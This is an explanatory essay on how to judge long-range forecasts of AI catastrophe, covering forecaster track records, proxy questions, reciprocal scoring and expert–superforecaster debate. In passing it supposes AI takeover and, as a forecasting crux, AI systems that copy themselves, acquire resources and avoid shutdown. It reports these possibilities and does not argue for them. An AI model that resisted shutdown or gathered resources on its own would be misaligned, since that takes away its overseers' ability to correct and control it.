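A forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 may stay unsettled until 2100, but governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI much sooner. They need other ways to judge the forecast, and researchers have tried four: forecasters' records on other questions, early events that should change a long-run estimate, agreement among skilled forecasters, and organised debate between people who disagree.

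### Whether a good record carries over

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions from the 2022 tournament on existential risk with their estimates of several long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Superforecasters gave lower estimates of AI risk than domain experts, but they weren't more accurate on the settled questions. The more accurate participants also didn't lean consistently towards high or low estimates. These findings weaken the argument that AI risk must be small because good forecasters say so.

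However, a null result on 38 questions can't show that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to stand out from chance, and luck in a short record makes real correlations look smaller. If only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs would show up as about 0.15 and could easily have gone undetected. The scores also combine largely unrelated subjects, such as AI benchmarks, bioweapons and carbon capture, so someone who understood AI but knew nothing about green hydrogen might get a middling score.

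The correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their risk estimates could be zero even if accurate forecasters were much better at judging long-run risk. Suppose the true risk is 1% and accurate forecasters all say 1%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 0.1% and half say 10%. The typical estimate is then about the same in both groups, and an analyst would notice the difference only by comparing the spread of the estimates.

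Forecasters with strong records also disagree with each other. Samotsvety is a forecasting team that recruited most of its members for their accuracy on public forecasting sites. Eleven members put a 25% chance on a takeover by misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with people's, by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2022). The median superforecaster in the tournament put a 0.38% chance on extinction from AI by 2100, about 66 times lower.

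Part of the gap comes from differences between the questions. A takeover need not kill everyone, and Samotsvety's question assumed that no other catastrophe would come before sufficiently advanced AI. The tournament also asked about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median superforecaster put the probability of this at 2.13%, which still leaves a twelvefold gap.

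Recruitment probably explains some of the rest. Samotsvety found some members through social connections, which tilted the team towards effective altruism, where worry about AI is common. The five members who were not closely involved in the movement before joining the team gave a combined estimate of 14%. But even with identical wording, members' answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%, a 350-fold difference in odds. We can therefore infer little about someone's view of AI risk from their skill at forecasting elections and economic figures.

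### Forecasts that took 25 years to settle

Direct evidence about long-range skill is scarce because a new experiment takes at least ten years to produce results, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes. In one experiment that has finished, Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers and split the scores into Murphy's terms.

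| Subject | Forecasters | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | Specialists | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| Nuclear proliferation | Others | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | Specialists | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.097 |
| Border changes | Others | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.092 |

All the forecasters were well calibrated. The proliferation specialists did better than the others almost entirely because their discrimination was twice as high. Among forecasts above 50%, 23% of the specialists' were false alarms, compared with 45% of the others'. But specialists in border disputes had no advantage on border questions. Expertise helped on one slow-moving subject in world politics but not on another, so there is little reason to assume that skill at forecasting AI benchmarks will carry over to AI catastrophes.

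The proliferation result also depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their status, and India and Pakistan tested weapons in the same year, 1998, so there were about two independent surprises. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

In 1997 Tetlock also asked about the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, which is more like an AI catastrophe. The table gives the average answers.

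| Forecasters | Within 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

The specialists have the better record so far, with a Brier score of 0.01 on the first two periods against 0.06 for the others, because they gave lower probabilities to an event that didn't happen. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the order, with scores of 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the others. The two groups gave almost the same probabilities for 50 and 100 years, so the specialists' better record doesn't help anyone choose a forecast for those periods.

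These answers can be checked for consistency before the outcome is known. A constant 5% risk per decade gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, over a century, which matches the specialists' answer. The others' 13% per decade gives 75%, but they said 42%. The check is rough because it uses group averages and assumes a constant risk. Forecasters whose answers are consistent have probably thought more carefully, but they could still have started from the wrong number. That starting number seems to depend heavily on general opinions. The more fragile the forecasters considered nuclear deterrence, the higher the chance they gave of nuclear war within a century, with a correlation of 0.77.

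### Early events that should change a long-run estimate

Proxy questions resolve soon and are meant to provide evidence about a question that won't. They work only if the early event is connected to the later one. The usual way to choose them is to ask forecasters which early events would change their minds about the later one.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the population below 5,000, and named reasonably likely events that would change that probability a lot. One event could depend on another, so each person's answers formed a branching tree. The researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews. Eight skilled forecasters, seven of them superforecasters, then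 estimated how likely each event was and what probability of extinction they would give if it happened and if it didn't.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate. A question about an event that would change her estimate greatly but will almost certainly not happen has a low value of information.

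In an example with numbers from Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some event at 20%. She would lower her risk estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Her answers are consistent because their average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, equals her present estimate (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). If it didn't, she would be contradicting herself.

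Her answers also imply that the event would happen in 5% of futures with a catastrophe and 25% of futures without one, a likelihood ratio of 1/5. So if it happens, she should divide her odds of catastrophe by five, from 1:3 to about 1:15, which is a probability of 6.2%.

The value of information is the improvement a forecaster expects in her logarithmic score from learning whether an event happened. If she puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%, she expects to score 0.562, where lower is better. Once she knows whether the event happened, she expects to score 0.533 on average. The improvement of 0.029 is about 5% of what she would gain from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will occur.

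With the Brier score, the value of information has the same form as Murphy's discrimination term:

0.2 × (0.062 − 0.25)² + 0.8 × (0.297 − 0.25)² = 0.0088

The largest possible value is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the event again gives her about 5% of the maximum. A proxy question is good if the forecaster expects its answer to discriminate between futures with a catastrophe and futures without one.

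McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

Even the best questions had low values. The top question, which settles in 2050, asks whether AI will cause large-scale deaths that meet an ineffectual response. It averaged 6.3% of the maximum. The best question that settles by 2030 scored 3.6%. It asks whether AI systems will cause serious administrative harm to a country's residents, for example by keeping at least 5% of voters from taking part in a national election. The most popular platform questions all scored below 0.3%.

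Value of information depends on what forecasters believe about the world, which may be wrong. Someone who thought that AI risk depended on sunspots would rate sunspot counts as highly informative. McCaslin and colleagues also had only eight raters, who made difficult conditional forecasts quickly. The experts tended to prefer questions about whether researchers had managed to align AI with human goals, and both groups valued questions about concrete harms. But the experts were all very worried about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the groups' preferences differed because of their training or their opinions.

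Nobody knows yet whether forecasters will change their minds as much as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking when the first questions settle in 2030. Writing these predictions down at least makes it harder for forecasters to change their criteria later. If the event in the example doesn't happen and the forecaster still says 25%, she should be able to explain what else she has learned since.

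### Rewarding forecasters for agreement

Another approach is to score people against other skilled forecasters. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to look for the truth. The 2022 tournament used this method for its long-run questions.

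Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions that would settle within weeks, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of Covid cases in India. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first group could win prizes for accuracy, the second could win them for matching the estimates of a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win them in a lottery. The second group was about as accurate as the first (p = 0.40 for the difference), and both were clearly more accurate than the third. On a measure that used each person's full range of estimates, the second group was slightly less accurate than the first.

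Rewarding people for agreeing with superforecasters can motivate them about as well as rewarding accuracy. But anyone could look up recent Covid figures and oil prices, so the easiest way to predict what a superforecaster would say was to look at good evidence. Evidence about AI catastrophe is much harder to find.

The mathematical model behind the method shows what goes wrong when the evidence is poor. A forecaster who states f loses satisfaction as f moves away from the truth θ and from the others' average forecast f̄:

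satisfaction = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)²

Here α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. The full model also subtracts the cost of her effort. Her best forecast is an average of what she thinks is true and what she expects the others to say, weighted by α and π. The model assumes that each person's information is right on average, with independent errors. She has no reason to expect the others to say anything different from what she believes, so she reports her own belief, and the errors cancel out in the group's average.

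When forecasters are paid for matching another team's forecasts, comparing the teams' forecasts can reveal random noise, which makes them differ, but not a bias that the teams share. If both teams' information is wrong in the same direction, they agree, and the prizes go to the people closest to the shared mistake. A forecaster who spots the mistake has a financial reason to hide it. Suppose she thinks the risk is 10% but expects the other team to say 1%, and the prize matters to her nine times as much as the truth does. Her best forecast is then (10% + 9 × 1%)/10 = 1.9%.

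Karger and colleagues argue that choosing forecasters with strong records makes shared bias unlikely, because superforecasters have been well calibrated on a broad range of questions. This is doubtful for AI, since superforecasters repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks. The researchers also considered a forecaster who has useful evidence that the other team may lack. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But if all 50 read the same few websites, they might all miss it.

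In the method's second test, in August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen forecasters to predict American deaths from Covid under 13 different policies. The teams ranked the policies in similar orders (a correlation of 0.83 for 2020), although they had not communicated. But both predicted too few deaths. Their combined median forecast without any new policy was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. About 379,000 people died in 2020, and about 317,000 had died in 2021 by the end of September.

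Their ranking of policies is harder to check. Later research supported some of it, such as the low rank of bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. The teams rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, but several studies found only weak evidence that such orders work. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order they described was stricter than most real ones.

Forecasters may also misreport their beliefs. Of 19 participants who answered a survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes done so, though by small amounts on average. Published forecasts would make it easier to guess what others will say, which is likely to be a growing problem for repeated surveys of AI risk.

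### What the two sides would still dispute

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration dealt with disagreement more directly by putting 22 people with opposing views on AI risk in contact. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know why the two sides disagreed and which events by 2030 would bring their views closer together. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

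The project ran for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants debated online and in moderated video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes, or questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk.

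Hardly anyone changed sides. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to GPT-4's release, not to the sceptics' arguments.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides also didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

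Such a discovery would raise the sceptics' estimate from roughly 0.1% to 1%, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the institute's research director. But they gave the discovery only about a 1% chance of happening, so they didn't expect to learn much from the question.

The two sides turned out to agree about more than their headline figures suggest:

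| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

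The last row includes outcomes short of extinction, such as a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being, which explains some of the agreement. The definition also matters in the rows for 2100, where changing the event from an existential catastrophe to the death of 60% of people multiplied the sceptics' estimate by eight but raised the worried group's by only about half.

Both sides expected powerful AI this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people in every relevant area, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disputes reflected different ideas about what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted arguments that needed several theoretical steps. The worried participants started from the fact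 that many species died out after humans arrived.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that one of the most informative cruxes for each side was whether its own members would change their minds. This may be sensible, because people whose judgement a forecaster trusts would probably change their minds only for a good reason. But it also means 11 people who agree may not provide 11 independent pieces of evidence.

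The study was small, and the researchers chose participants for their opposing views, so it doesn't show how common either view is. But it shows that motivated, well-informed people can understand each other and still expect to disagree in 2030.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore forecasters' estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the principle that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify the restriction to them. A forecaster can justify a probability using past cases, a tested theory or a good forecasting record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for extinction caused by AI.

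Car insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers, and statisticians call such a group of cases a reference class. Asteroid researchers have never seen an impact that ended civilisation, but they have seen thousands of small ones and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nothing similar exists for AI. Animal extinctions and past industrial revolutions provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

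Both sides in the adversarial collaboration used reference classes. The sceptics used the usual pace of change, and the worried participants used species that met a more intelligent one. Both classes have some relevance, but they support opposite conclusions, and there is no record to show which one to trust. This is enough to explain why the estimates differ so much.

In their argument about track records, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One knows the exact probability of every event. The other does too, but never gives a forecast below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million questions for the logarithmic score to have a 95% chance of ranking the first forecaster higher, and around a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that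 nobody could detect a forecaster who always exaggerates tiny risks.

The test requires an enormous number of questions mostly because of its design. The forecasters answer different questions, which makes luck matter much more, and they disagree only about the 1% of questions whose true probability is below 1%. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough with either score, and about 1,000 if the questions covered only events with true probabilities below 1%. A weather service could collect that many, so exaggeration is detectable in principle. But there will never be 1,000 independent questions about rare AI disasters, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the case that concerns them.

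Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that forecast it. This is plausible, and Samotsvety's lower figure for its less involved members fits it. Another of their reasons is less convincing. They think the logarithmic score's unlimited penalty will push an uncertain forecaster to choose the top of her range. But someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% gets her best expected score by saying 0.505%, the average of the two, which is her real probability and not an exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the average is the best answer.

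In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters did no better than specialists overall and worse than them on AI. These results don't support trusting superforecasters over AI experts. Some people would make that choice if they had to trust anyone, because past research found that specialists forecast worse. But in Tetlock and colleagues' study, specialists forecast nuclear proliferation better than other people.

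Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record of forecasting AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, is evidence that a forecaster will do well on future milestones.

### What explicit numbers are good for

In his interview, Karger counters that people who debate AI policy already assume the risk is or isn't big enough to matter, but rarely say how big they think it is. If experts say 6% and superforecasters say 1%, a politician can say which is closer to her own view and why. Karger accepts that both figures might be wrong and that researchers don't know how to get good probabilities for very unlikely events. He also thinks policymakers find it hard to rely on a number without an explanation.

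He compares these estimates with surveys of professional forecasters' inflation expectations, which have run since the 1960s. The comparison is limited because inflation figures arrive regularly, so economists can find out which forecasters to trust. A repeated survey on extinction could show that opinions have changed, but not whether they have improved.

The adversarial collaboration is good evidence for Karger's main claim. Without numbers, the sceptics might have seemed to doubt that AI would ever become powerful or dangerous. Their forecasts showed that they expected both, but much later. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives another example of numbers showing the size of a disagreement. It reports that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this is about a thousand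 times higher than they would associate with optimism, which puts their own threshold at roughly 0.015%.

However, identifying a disagreement doesn't settle it, and the best early questions would close only a small part of the gap. Explicit numbers can also suggest false precision. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that experts turn vague fears into exact figures, which politicians then turn back into vague fears.

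Some decisions are the same across the whole range of forecasts. Suppose a precaution would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. It is worth paying up to 0.012% of the loss from a catastrophe if the risk is the sceptics' 0.12%, and up to 2% if it is the worried group's 20%. Both groups should support the precaution if it costs less than 0.012% of the loss and oppose it if it costs more than 2%. The decision depends on whose forecast is right only if the cost is between those amounts.

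Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think it would probably increase the risk, but that is also a forecast without a track record behind it. They answer similar objections by arguing that the burden of proof falls on people who want to limit freedom, which is a political principle and doesn't make their forecast more reliable.

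The dispute may matter over a narrower range of probabilities than the figures suggest. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.
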